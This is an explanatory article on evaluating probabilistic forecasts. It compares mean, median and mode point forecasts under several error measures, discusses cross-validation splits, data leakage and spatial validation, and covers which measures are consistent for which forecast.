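# Measuring the error of probabilistic forecasts: ME, MAE, MARE, RMSE, RRMSE and correlation

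## Predictive distributions, point forecasts and held-out errors

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution, called a predictive distribution, for an unknown quantity such as tomorrow's rainfall or the permeability of a rock at an unmeasured spot. Checking this distribution is awkward because the outcome is a single value. Statisticians usually take one number from the distribution, compare it with the outcome, and average the errors over many cases.

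The measured accuracy of a forecast depends on which point forecast is taken from the predictive distribution and on which error measure is used. It can also vary by chance from one series to another. In *Stochastic Processes with Modified Lognormal Distribution Featuring Flexible Upper Tail*, Hristopulos, Baxevani and Kaniadakis (2025) took the median and the mode from the same predictive distributions and scored both by six common measures. The mode did better than the median on all six for the one simulated series they examined closely, but worse on all six when they averaged over 500 such series.

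### One distribution, several numbers

Rainfall makes a good first example because weather services publish the arithmetic. The National Weather Service's *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting*, a guide from the US weather agency, starts from a forecast of 0.80 inches with a 70% chance of rain. The 0.80 is an average over wet and dry outcomes together. Dividing it by 0.70 gives about 1.14 inches, the average amount if it rains at all. The forecasters then assume that the amount, given rain, follows an exponential distribution, in which small amounts are the most likely and larger ones become steadily rarer. The chance of getting at least $r$ inches is therefore

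$$P(\text{rain} \ge r) = 0.70\, e^{-r/1.14}.$$

For one inch, this is about 29%. The formula works for any positive amount, so it describes the whole predictive distribution, with the remaining 30% of the probability at zero.

Someone who wants a single figure could use the mean, the median or the mode. The mean, 0.80 inches, is the average rainfall over many days with this same forecast. The median is the amount that the rain is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Setting the formula equal to one half and solving gives 0.38 inches, less than half the mean. The mode is the most probable value, or for a smooth curve the value at its peak. Here it is zero, which has a 30% chance, far more than any other single amount.

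All three describe the same forecast correctly, but they differ because the distribution is skewed. A small chance of very heavy rain raises the mean but barely changes the median. As a result, the chance that the rain will reach its mean of 0.80 inches is only about 35%. Amburn and Frederick, of the agency's Tulsa office, make the same point about a day when rain is certain and the mean is 0.50 inches, where the chance of reaching the mean is 36.8%.

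The mean, median and mode move closer together as the skew lessens. For widespread events with a rain probability of 90% or more, the agency switches to a gamma distribution, a curve whose peak lies above zero. If rain is certain and the mean is 0.90 inches, the median is about 0.80 inches and the mode is 0.60 inches. In a symmetric bell curve the mean, median and mode coincide, so all three give the same point forecast.

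A point forecast is a single number, and readers can't tell from the number alone which feature of the distribution it is. The guide's arithmetic treats the published rainfall figure as a mean. The Weather Prediction Center, another branch of the same agency, treats its forecasters' rainfall figure as a mode. According to its *About WPC's Probabilistic and Percentile QPF Products*, the center combines that figure with about sixty runs of weather models, then draws a skewed curve that peaks at the forecasters' figure and has the same spread as the whole collection. A figure of 0.80 inches for the same town could therefore be a mean on one map and a mode on another.

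Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argued that forecasts of an uncertain future ought to be distributions, but devoted the paper to single-number forecasts because they are still used for decisions, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and reasons of tradition. A reservoir manager, for example, can study the whole distribution but has to open the gate by one amount. People who ask for a single number seldom specify which summary of the distribution they want. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who note that some forecasters may report means and others medians or modes, because nobody has defined "best" in "best prediction". Any of these can be the right answer, depending on the measure of error.

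A predictor is a rule that turns predictive distributions into point forecasts. Taking the median and taking the mode are different predictors, even when both use the same model with the same parameters. Hristopulos and colleagues compared the two in this setting.

### The error and its sign

Write $y$ for the observed value, $x$ for the point forecast and

$$e = y - x$$

for the error. If the forecast was 0.80 inches and 0.50 fell, the error is −0.30 inches. A negative error means that the forecast was too high, and a positive error means that it was too low.

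Many authors subtract in the opposite order. Gneiting writes the forecast error as $x - y$, and *Error measures*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, defines it as forecast minus demand. Under their convention, the rainfall error above is +0.30, and a positive average means the forecasts run too high. *A parsimonious, computationally efficient machine learning method for spatial regression* (Žukovič and Hristopulos, 2023) uses true value minus prediction, the same order as $y - x$. Of the six measures, only the mean error (ME), the average of the signed errors, depends on this choice. Taking absolute values or squaring removes the difference, and correlation does not use the errors. A reader who assumes the wrong convention will misread the sign of every ME and correct forecasts in the wrong direction.

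### Why the data must be new to the model

Fitting a model means adjusting it to match the data at hand, so how well it matches those data afterwards partly reflects the adjustment. O'Reilly's *Selecting a model* gives an extreme case. For any ten points on a graph, no two directly above one another, some polynomial of degree nine or less passes through all ten, so its error on them is zero. If the ten points are a random sample from a larger population, the rest of the population almost certainly does not lie on that curve. A straight line that misses all ten by a little may come much closer to the rest.

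The remedy is to measure error only on held-out data, often called the test set, which are observations not used to fit the model. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a textbook section, states that the accuracy of forecasts can be determined only from new data that were not used in the fitting.

Errors on the fitting data can be larger or smaller than errors on the test data, so adding a margin to them is not a reliable correction. Hyndman's *Forecasting in R* reports both for one model. The root mean square error, which gives a typical size of miss, was 52.6 on the fitting data and only 35.1 on the test data. But the average signed error rose from 9.9 to 21.6, so the forecasts fell short by more than twice as much on average. A stretch of test data can be easier or harder to forecast than the stretch before it, and the fitting errors do not reliably indicate which it will be.

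In the 2025 experiment, each simulated series had 1,024 values. Hristopulos and colleagues fitted the model to the first 973 values and computed every error on the last 51.

### One realization or many

Held-out data avoid the problem of testing a model on the data used to fit it, but doubt remains because the data could have come out differently. A random process is a rule that involves chance, and a realization is one complete data set or series drawn from that process. Last year's daily rainfall at one station is a realization. The same climate could have produced storms on other days, but we can observe only one version of that year.

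Real data nearly always come as a single realization. Hristopulos and colleagues also worked with 1,600 permeability measurements, one at each point of a grid 40 centimeters square on a single slab of Berea sandstone. The errors depend on which points are held out, so it is worth trying different choices. Žukovič and Hristopulos, for example, made 100 random splits of 259 soil measurements from the Swiss Jura. Because all the splits draw on the same measurements, they show how much the result depends on the split, but not much about how it would change at another site.

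Simulation removes that limit. To make one of their series, Hristopulos and colleagues drew independent random numbers from a bell curve and combined them so that the correlation between values oscillated and faded as the time between them grew. They then passed each value through a formula that turned the bell curve into a distribution with two peaks. Repeating this with new random numbers gives another series from the same process, as many times as computing resources allow. The experimenter also knows the true parameters and can check whether the fitted model recovered them.

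Results from simulated series apply only to the kind of process simulated. A predictor that does better on average over 500 simulated series has a real advantage for processes of that kind, provided the margin is large compared with the chance variation between series. Simulating more series does not show whether sandstone or rainfall resembles the simulated process.

### The six measures

No single measure of error has become standard. Gneiting found 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that reported an average error. Of these, 21 used squared error, 10 used absolute error and 8 used absolute percentage error, with some papers using more than one. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, absolute percentage error was instead the most common of these measures, used by 44% to 52% of respondents.

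The six measures that Hristopulos and colleagues reported cover all of these habits. In the table, $n$ is the number of held-out values, $e_i = y_i - x_i$ is the error on the $i$-th value, and a bar marks an average over all $n$ values. The last column applies each formula to four invented wet days, with observed rainfall of 0.50, 1.00, 0.20 and 2.00 inches and forecasts of 0.60, 0.80, 0.40 and 1.40 inches. The errors are −0.10, 0.20, −0.20 and 0.60 inches.

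| Measure | Formula | Unit | Best value | Question | Four wet days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean error (ME) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i$ | Same as the data | 0 | Do the forecasts run too low or too high on average? | 0.125 in |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \lvert e_i\rvert$ | Same as the data | 0 | How large is the average miss, in either direction? | 0.275 in |
| Root mean square error (RMSE) | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i^2}$ | Same as the data | 0 | How large are the misses if big ones count extra? | 0.335 in |
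| Mean absolute relative error (MARE) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \left\lvert \frac{e_i}{y_i}\right\rvert$ | None; often a percentage | 0 | How large is the average miss as a share of the observed value? | 0.425 |
| Relative root mean square error (RRMSE) | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum \left(\frac{e_i}{y_i}\right)^2}$ | None; often a percentage | 0 | How large are those shares if big ones count extra? | 0.541 |
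| Pearson correlation (R) | $\frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$ | None; from −1 to +1 | +1 | Do forecasts and observations rise and fall together along a straight line? | 0.997 |

Perfect forecasts reach the best value on every row, except that MARE and RRMSE are undefined if any observed value is zero, and R is undefined if all the observations are equal. Only perfect forecasts reach the best value of MAE, RMSE, MARE or RRMSE, but ME can be zero and R can be 1 even when every forecast is wrong.

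The names of these measures vary between papers. *Mean absolute percentage error*, or MAPE, is MARE multiplied by 100. *Prediction of Solar Flare Size and Time-to-Flare Using Support Vector Machine Regression* (2015) uses "relative mean error" for the plain average of signed errors, without dividing by the observed values. Relative versions of RMSE are more ambiguous, because authors divide by different quantities. *Prediction of High-Performance Computing Input/Output Variability and Its Application to Optimization* (2020) includes a measure that divides the RMSE by the mean of the observed values. On the four wet days this gives 0.36, compared with 0.54 when each error is first divided by its own observed value.

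RMSE also has a variant that divides the sum of squares by $n - 1$ instead of the $n$ in the table. The chemistry paper *Gaussian Process-Based Refinement of Dispersion Corrections* (Proppe, Gugler and Reiher, 2019) uses it. With four values, the variant raises the result from 0.335 to 0.387 inches. With the 51 held-out values of the 2025 experiment, it would raise the result by 1%.

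## Splitting the data before measuring error

All six measures use held-out values. Holding out different values can change the result threefold for the same model, because each way of splitting the data creates a different prediction problem.

A hypothetical river shows the size of the effect. Its daily level is normally distributed around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 10 inches. The correlation between levels is 0.9 for consecutive days, 0.9² for days two apart, and so on. The forecaster knows all this exactly and always issues the best forecast the remaining data allow. Always forecasting the average would give an RMSE of 10 inches.

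| Split | Use it imitates | Expected RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cut, last 51 days held out | Forecasting the next 51 days in one go | 9.6 in |
| Rolling origin, seven days ahead | Forecasting a week ahead, with new data every day | 8.8 in |
| Rolling origin, one day ahead | Forecasting tomorrow, with new data every day | 4.4 in |
| Leave-one-out | Filling in one missing day | 3.2 in |
| Ten random folds | Filling in scattered missing days | 3.4 in |
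| Repeated random splits, 10% held out | Filling in scattered missing days | 3.4 in |
| Blocks of ten days left out | Filling in a ten-day gap | 6.2 in |

### Forecasting from the end of a series

The simplest split cuts the series once. The model learns from everything before the cut and forecasts everything after it. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls this a fixed origin, where the origin is the last value available to the model. The distance from the origin to the value being forecast is the horizon. A fixed origin suits forecasting competitions because the organizers can keep the test values secret. But a single series then yields only one forecast at each horizon, all from the same stretch of time. For example, a shop that tests its sales forecasts only on December learns little about how accurate they would be in March.

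Hristopulos and colleagues used this split in the 2025 experiment and called it cross-validation. The term more often means splitting the data several times, so it is worth checking how many splits a study used.

With a rolling origin, the analyst makes a forecast, moves the cut between training and test data forward, and forecasts again using the newly included values. Repeating this gives many errors at each horizon. At each move, the analyst can keep all the earlier training data (an expanding window) or drop the oldest values to keep the length fixed (a rolling window). The analyst can also refit the model at every move or only feed it the new values, and should do whichever the eventual user will do.

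The same model has a different error at each horizon. In the model of Hristopulos and colleagues, before the final transformation, the forecast is the average of the process plus a weighted sum of past departures from that average. The weights depend on how strongly the past values correlate with the one to be forecast. As that correlation fades, the forecast returns to the average and its uncertainty grows to the full spread of the process. For the river, a forecast $h$ days ahead keeps a fraction $0.9^h$ of today's departure from the average, and its RMSE in inches is

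$$10\sqrt{1-0.9^{2h}}.$$

The error is 4.4 inches at one day ahead, 8.8 at seven and 9.9 at twenty. The 9.6 inches for the single split combines errors from 51 different horizons. The errors in the 2025 experiment also combine horizons, because Hristopulos and colleagues did not update the model as they moved through the last 51 values. Their one-step-ahead forecasts of the same values were much closer to the data.

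One-step forecasts can also look better on a graph than they are. Hewamalage and colleagues plotted a random walk, a series in which every change is random, against forecasts that just repeat the latest value. The forecast line follows the series one step behind, and readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines rather than the vertical gap, which is the forecast error.

### Leaving out single values, folds and blocks

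In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst holds out one value, predicts it from all the others and repeats this for every value. Each fit uses nearly all the data, but the method needs as many fits as there are values and can produce a spurious negative correlation between forecasts and observations. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the values at random into k groups, often five or ten, and holds out each group in turn. With repeated random splits, the analyst draws a new test set each time, so some values may be tested several times and others never. Žukovič and Hristopulos used repeated random splits with their Swiss soil data.

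Leaving out blocks removes a run of consecutive days or a patch of a map. When the data cover both places and times, the analyst can also leave out a time slice (every place at one moment). Hristopulos and Agou (2020), in *Stochastic Local Interaction Model with Sparse Precision Matrix for Space-Time Interpolation*, did this with hourly ozone readings from stations across France and found a correlation of 0.96 between predictions and readings. At most stations, the predictions used data from the two hours before and the two hours after the missing one. The 0.96 therefore measures how well the model fills in a missing hour, not how well it forecasts ozone, because a forecaster would not have the two later hours.

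Watson, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction & Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data*, gave names to the errors that these splits estimate:

- **Imputation error** applies to missing times at places that have a monitor. Random folds estimate it.
- **Interpolation error** applies to places without a monitor that lie among others with one. Leaving out one location's whole history at a time estimates it.
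- **Extrapolation error** applies to distant places. Leaving out a location together with a buffer zone around it estimates this error.
- **Replication error** applies to a new realization of the whole process. A buffer wide enough to remove all correlation appears to estimate it.

In one set of simulations, where the aim was interpolation, leaving out locations gave estimates close to the true error for all three models. Random folds greatly underestimated the error of the two more flexible models, and buffers overestimated it for all three.

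### Why random splits flatter a model

Random folds give an RMSE of 3.4 inches for the river's level, but even the best possible forecast of tomorrow's level has an RMSE of 4.4 inches. The random-fold error is lower because a random split scatters the held-out days through the record, which usually leaves the days next to them in the training data. With ten folds, about 81% of held-out days have both neighbours in the training data, and about 99% have at least one. Levels on neighbouring days are so similar that the model can predict a held-out day almost by averaging the days on either side. If the river stood 12 inches above average on Monday and 16 on Wednesday, the best guess for Tuesday is 13.9, but a real forecast for Tuesday can't use Wednesday's level.

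On a map, a held-out point may likewise have training points all around it, while much of the mapped area is far from any measurement.

Flexible models benefit more from these neighbours, so a random split can also lead us to pick the wrong model. Watson and colleagues fitted three models to ozone readings from 186 monitors during the California wildfires of 2008: a simple linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and kriging (which weights nearby measurements by their correlation). For the week of July 28, random folds gave the random forest a mean squared error of 0.042, against 0.070 for kriging and 0.074 for the regression. When the researchers held out whole locations instead, kriging had the lowest error.

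Newer studies also find that random splitting gives errors that are too low, but it does not always change the ranking of models. *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025) tests models of fine-particle air pollution. Moving from random folds to spatial blocks raised one model's RMSE from 0.41 to 0.53 and lowered its correlation from 0.79 to 0.69, but did not change the conclusions about which models did better. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) predicts a non-return rate for small areas called tracts. One model's RMSE rose from 3.9 to 5.0 percentage points, and two models swapped places, though they differed by less than 0.05 of a point both before and after. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) describes work by Chittamuru and colleagues,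 who found that random splitting could change the ranking of models for a ship's fuel use, measured every second.

Random folds can be valid for a time series if the model predicts each value only from a fixed number of values before it, the series keeps the same statistical behaviour over time, and the model's errors are uncorrelated with one another. Hewamalage and colleagues support this with theory and experiments by Bergmeir and colleagues (2018). For the river, random folds would then give an error of 4.4 inches, which is correct for forecasts one day ahead.

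### The dispute over maps

The choice of split can decide whether a map looks useful. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) collected examples in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* using R², roughly the share of the variation the predictions account for. For a map of forest biomass in central Africa, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the evaluation method. For a global map of nematode worms, it was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones. Several research groups concluded that random folds make maps look too accurate, and recommended keeping test points well away from training points.

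Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They defined a map's accuracy as its error over every cell of the map. Measuring new cells chosen at random gives an unbiased estimate of this error, however strongly neighbouring cells are correlated. Some test cells will lie next to training cells, but so will some of the cells that users look up. Spatial cross-validation tests only cells far from the training data, which are usually the hardest to predict.

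To test this, they took an existing map of forest biomass in a 928 by 1,642 kilometer rectangle of the Amazon basin and treated it as the truth. They drew 500 cells as training data, fitted a random forest using 28 environmental variables, and compared the RMSE from each kind of split with the true RMSE over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates when the training cells were evenly spaced or purely random, but underestimated the RMSE when the cells were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated it, and leave-one-out with a 350-kilometer buffer did so by a wide margin in all three patterns.

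Both sides therefore accept that random folds underestimate error on clustered data, which are common in ecology. They disagree about what to do when collecting a new random sample isn't feasible. Milà and colleagues (2022) proposed nearest-neighbour distance matching, which compares the distances from each place on the map to its nearest training point with the distances from each held-out point to the nearest point still in the training data. The method chooses the split that makes the two distributions as similar as possible, so that predicting the held-out points is about as hard as predicting across the map.

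The original version was a form of leave-one-out and too slow for large data sets. In *kNNDM*, Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues adapted it to k folds. Their program first checks whether the training points are clustered, and uses ordinary random folds if they aren't. Otherwise it tries many ways of grouping nearby points into folds and keeps the one with the closest match. They tested it on a simulated map of the Iberian peninsula, with 100 training points arranged in five patterns, each repeated 100 times. The matched folds gave reasonably reliable error estimates in every pattern. Random folds failed on clustered points, and spatial folds overstated the error in nearly every case.

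Matching distances is not always enough. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) simulated samples that favoured one end of an environmental gradient, and distance matching did not remove the bias. Weighting the held-out errors so that the test points resembled the whole map in both distance and environment removed nearly all of it. They then mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities, so the usual methods, including random folds, appeared to overstate the error for the whole country. The weighted estimates were typically 15–35% lower. But the weighting relied heavily on a few stations, so the 503 stations provided only about as much information as 63 equally weighted ones.

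A sample can also be too different from the mapped area for any split to work. In *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity*, Wang, Khodadadzadeh and Zurita-Milla (2024) measured this difference by training a classifier to tell sampled places from the places to be predicted. The score ran from 0%, when the classifier could only guess, to 100%, when it was always right. In 1,000 prediction tasks on each of two data sets, random folds usually estimated the error most accurately when the score was below about 30%. Spatial methods became better as the difference grew, and no method was accurate from 90% upward. Linnenbrink and colleagues found a similar limit when they reran the Amazon experiment in 2026 with four sampling patterns. Distance matching worked well in three of them. In the fourth, the map extended into a region with no training points, and both distance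 matching and spatial blocks underestimated the error.

The simulations support choosing a split that matches the intended use, rather than always using or always avoiding spatial cross-validation. Wadoux and colleagues agree with their critics that a new random sample of the mapped area is still better.

### Signs of a bad split

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage as developing a model with information that will be unavailable for the intended prediction. Leakage can come from a random split that separates correlated neighbours, or from any split that puts duplicates, such as two copies of a record or overlapping pieces of one recording, on opposite sides. One warning sign is a sharp rise in error when the analyst holds out whole patients, devices or places instead of single records.

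Many forecasting programs cut a series into overlapping windows, each with several days of inputs and a day to predict. Leakage can also occur if the analyst makes these windows before splitting the data, because some training windows will then contain test days. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on 1,462 days of temperatures. With ten folds, making the windows first lowered the RMSE by as much as 20.5%, from 2.89 to 2.30. With one or two cuts in time order, the effect was usually below 5%, probably because fewer windows included days from both sides of a cut.

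Preprocessing all the data before splitting it is a less obvious mistake. *Rescaling and other forms of unsupervised preprocessing introduce bias into cross-validation* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) showed that even rescaling the inputs by their overall mean and spread can bias the measured error up or down. Moscovich and Rosset found this kind of preprocessing in 7 of 20 papers in the journal *Science* that used cross-validation. The remedy is to calculate the rescaling from the training data alone, fit the model, and then apply the same rescaling to the test data, repeating the whole procedure for every split. The transformation in the model of Hristopulos and colleagues needs the same treatment, because it has a parameter that they estimate from data.

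The inputs must also be available when the forecast is due. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses a summary of the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so people who work from nine to five can only use it as a same-day model.

Even a split without leakage can have too short a test segment. Because the river's level changes slowly, 51 consecutive days determine its average only about as well as three unrelated days would. An unusually wet month could dominate every error measure.

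The test segment may also differ from the conditions in which people will use the model. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a sudden change comes only after the data end, no split of the data will reveal the error it causes. For example, if engineers dam a river next year, any split of the old record will measure the model's error only for the river without a dam.

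## Choosing one number from the predictive distribution

After choosing a split, the analyst chooses which number to take from each predictive distribution. If the distribution is skewed, no single number is best on every measure. A forecaster who knows the distribution exactly minimizes RMSE by reporting the mean and MAE by reporting the median. Minimizing MARE or RRMSE usually requires a number below both.

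### The best number for each measure

Let $Y$ be the unknown value, $\mu$ its mean and $x$ the point forecast. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$E[(Y-x)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mu - x)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on the forecast. The other term is zero when $x = \mu$ and positive otherwise, so the mean minimizes expected squared error. The mean also minimizes RMSE, because a smaller squared error has a smaller square root.

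For absolute error, imagine raising the forecast by a tiny amount. The error grows by that amount if the outcome is below the forecast and shrinks by the same amount if it is above. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the outcome is at most $x$, expected absolute error therefore changes at the rate

$$F(x) - (1 - F(x)) = 2F(x) - 1.$$

This rate is negative below the median and positive above it, so the expected absolute error is lowest at the median. In the earlier rainfall example, a forecast equal to the mean of 0.80 inches has a 65% chance of being too high. Lowering the forecast reduces the absolute error more often than it increases it, until the forecast reaches the median of 0.38 inches. Over many such days, forecasting the median instead of the mean reduces the MAE from 0.79 to 0.73 inches but raises the RMSE from 1.09 to 1.17 inches.

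The same balancing argument applies to MARE, except that each outcome $y$ has weight $1/y$, so the same miss counts for more when the outcome is small. If the predictive density is $f(y)$, the best forecast is the median of the density proportional to $f(y)/y$. Gneiting calls this the (−1)-median. According to *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021), it is never above the ordinary median and is sometimes much lower.

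For example, a gamma distribution with density $y e^{-y}$ has a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. Dividing the density by $y$ gives $e^{-y}$, whose median, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, is the forecast with the lowest expected MARE. This forecast is about a third of the mean.

For RRMSE, expanding the square gives

$$E\left[\left(\frac{Y-x}{Y}\right)^2\right] = 1 - 2x\,E[1/Y] + x^2\,E[1/Y^2].$$

This is a parabola in $x$, with its lowest point at

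$$x = \frac{E[1/Y]}{E[1/Y^2]}.$$

For squared relative error, the best forecast is the mean of the predictive distribution after reweighting by $1/y^2$, a result Gneiting credits to Park and Stefanski (1998). Both relative measures follow from Gneiting's proof that if we multiply an error measure by a weight that depends only on the outcome, the best forecast becomes the same feature, such as the mean or median, of the reweighted distribution. The formulas require positive outcomes and can fail when very small outcomes are too likely.

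ME and R do not fit this scheme. Reporting the mean gives an expected ME of zero, but other forecasts can do the same, and R is not an average of separate errors.

### Consistent measures

Gneiting takes the term "consistent" from Murphy and Daan (1985). A measure $S(x, y)$, such as squared error, is consistent for a feature $T$, such as the mean, if for every distribution $F$ under consideration and every number $x$

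$$E_F[S(T(F), Y)] \le E_F[S(x, Y)].$$

Forecasters who believe $F$ cannot lower their expected error by reporting a number other than the requested feature. The measure is strictly consistent if every other number has a higher expected error.

Several measures can be consistent for the same feature. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and so is $y/x - \ln(y/x) - 1$, which economists use for the volatility of asset prices. Absolute error is consistent for the median, and so is the absolute difference between the logarithms of forecast and outcome. Researchers can therefore score one set of forecasts by several measures without contradiction if the measures are all consistent for the same feature, and Gneiting accepts the common advice to use multiple measures on that condition. MAE, RMSE, MARE and RRMSE do not meet this condition, because each has a different best forecast.

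Consistency concerns expected errors when the forecaster's distribution is correct. On a short test segment, a worse choice can have the lower error by chance. A model with the wrong distribution can also have the wrong median, and another number from that distribution may be closer to the true median. Either could explain why the mode beat the median even on MAE in the one series that Hristopulos and colleagues examined closely.

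### What the mode is best for

The mode is the best forecast for someone who cares only about being exactly right. Suppose a hospital forecasts tomorrow's number of births and scores the forecast 0 if it is exactly right and 1 otherwise. The expected score is one minus the probability of the number reported, so it is lowest for the most probable number. For counts, this zero-one error is strictly consistent for the mode, and Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) note in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that it is essentially the only strictly consistent measure.

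The method fails for continuous quantities such as depth of rain, because the probability of hitting any exact value is zero, so every forecast has an expected score of 1. One fix is to count a forecast as a hit if it falls within a tolerance $c$ of the outcome. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the interval of length $2c$ that holds the most probability. This midpoint approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks, but for any fixed tolerance the two generally differ.

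Gneiting did not know whether some other measure would be strictly consistent for the mode. Heinrich showed in 2014 that none exists if the distribution can have any density. That proof relied on very tall peaks containing almost no probability, which are rare in practice, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler later proved that none exists even if every density is continuous and has a single peak.

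Their argument starts with a density that is almost flat over an interval, except for a tiny peak at $x_1$. A strictly consistent measure must give $x_1$ a lower expected error than another point $x_2$. If the peak moves to $x_2$, the order must reverse. As the peaks shrink, both densities approach the same flat one, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ must have equal expected errors under the flat density. This holds for every interval that contains both points. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler deduce that, for almost every outcome, the measure would have to give every forecast the same score, which would make it useless.

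Dearborn and Frongillo found in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) that the mode also cannot be calculated indirectly, by having a forecaster report a few other features that each have their own consistent measure.

A low value on an ordinary error measure is therefore not, in general, evidence that a predictor has located the mode correctly, though the mode may still be a good forecast.

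### A skilled forecaster who loses

Gneiting built a simulation to show what happens when the measure and the forecast do not match. It concerns the daily value of a volatile asset. Each value $Y_t$ is the square of a random number $Z_t$, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and a variance that changes from day to day:

$$Y_t = Z_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 0.20\,Z_{t-1}^2 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.05.$$

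Three invented forecasters predict the asset's value one day ahead, 100,000 times. Its long-run average is 1. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and reports the true mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. Gneiting later adds Mr. Bayes, who knows as much as the statistician but is also told the error measure in advance and reports the best prediction under that measure.

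| Forecaster | Mean squared error | MAE | MARE | Mean error relative to the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the first three forecasters, the statistician does best only on squared error. The pessimist, who ignores all the data, has a slightly lower MAE and a far lower MARE. The optimist does best on the last measure, which divides each absolute error by the forecast instead of the observed value.

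The statistician has a higher MAE than the pessimist because the mean is a poor forecast under MAE when the distribution is this skewed. The square of a normal variable with mean zero falls below its own mean about 68% of the time, so the statistician's forecasts are usually too high. Its median is only 0.455 times its mean. A constant forecast of zero would have an MAE of about 1.00, since each error would equal the asset's value. The pessimist's constant forecast of 0.05 does slightly better, enough to beat the statistician's 0.97. Mr. Bayes has the same knowledge as the statistician but multiplies the statistician's forecasts by 0.455, which lowers the MAE to 0.86.

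The enormous MARE values come from days when the asset was worth almost nothing and even a small error was thousands of times the observed value. Such days are common enough in this process that the (−1)-median does not exist, and the expected MARE always falls as the forecast approaches zero. Mr. Bayes therefore reports 0.0000000001. His error is almost exactly 100% of the observed value every day, which gives a MARE of 1.00, the lowest in the column by a factor of 14,000.

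Dividing by the forecast has the opposite effect, because a miss of a given size counts for less when the forecast is high. The best forecast under this measure is 2.366 times the mean. The optimist's forecast of 5 is usually much higher than that, but it still scores better than the mean.

The statistician had the right distribution all along and would have won on every measure if told which one to expect.

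### A lognormal example

Gneiting's process is an extreme case. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, is a milder and more common one. Let the logarithm have mean 0 and standard deviation $s = 0.5$. The mean, median and mode are then

$$e^{s^2/2} = 1.133, \qquad e^0 = 1, \qquad e^{-s^2} = 0.779.$$

The next table gives the long-run value of each measure for a forecaster who always reports one of these numbers. The lowest value in each column is in bold.

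| Predictor | Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MARE | RRMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.133 | 0.447 | **0.604** | 0.505 | 0.741 |
| Median | 1.000 | **0.434** | 0.618 | 0.434 | 0.618 |
| Mode | 0.779 | 0.475 | 0.700 | **0.383** | **0.485** |

The mean, median and mode all come from the same, correct distribution, and each is best on at least one measure. Choosing the mean instead of the median raises MAE by only 3%, but choosing the mode raises it by 10%. The mean's RRMSE is 53% higher than the mode's.

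The mode gives the lowest MARE because, for a lognormal distribution, it equals the (−1)-median. Dividing a lognormal density by $y$ gives another lognormal with median $e^{-s^2}$, which is the mode of the original. This doesn't contradict the proof that no measure is strictly consistent for the mode, because the equality doesn't hold for one-peaked distributions in general. The gamma distribution above, for example, has mode 1 and (−1)-median 0.693. The best forecast for RRMSE is somewhat lower than the lognormal's mode, at $e^{-1.5s^2}$, or 0.687, and reduces the RRMSE to 0.470.

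The mode is also the most often close to the outcome, as the zero-one error suggests. It comes within 0.25 of the outcome 42% of the time, compared with 39% for the median and 34% for the mean. A forecaster who wants small errors often and doesn't mind a few large ones might reasonably prefer the mode.

The gaps between these point forecasts grow as the distribution becomes more skewed. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) plots a more skewed lognormal series in which the mean is about 4.5, the median about 2.5 and the (−1)-median about 1. All three are correctly calculated from the same distribution, but the largest is more than four times the smallest.

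Correlation does not help to choose between the mean, median and mode here. If the logarithm's mean changes from day to day while its standard deviation stays at 0.5, every mean forecast is 1.133 times that day's median forecast, and every mode forecast is 0.779 times it. Multiplying all the forecasts by the same positive number leaves R unchanged, so the three predictors have identical correlations with the observations. R could differ between them only if the spread or shape of the distribution also changed from day to day.

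### Naming the measure or the feature

Gneiting accepts two ways of asking for forecasts. The person asking can announce the error measure in advance, so that forecasters can report whatever number is best for it. Or they can ask for a particular feature of the predictive distribution, such as the mean, and score the answers only by measures that are consistent for that feature.

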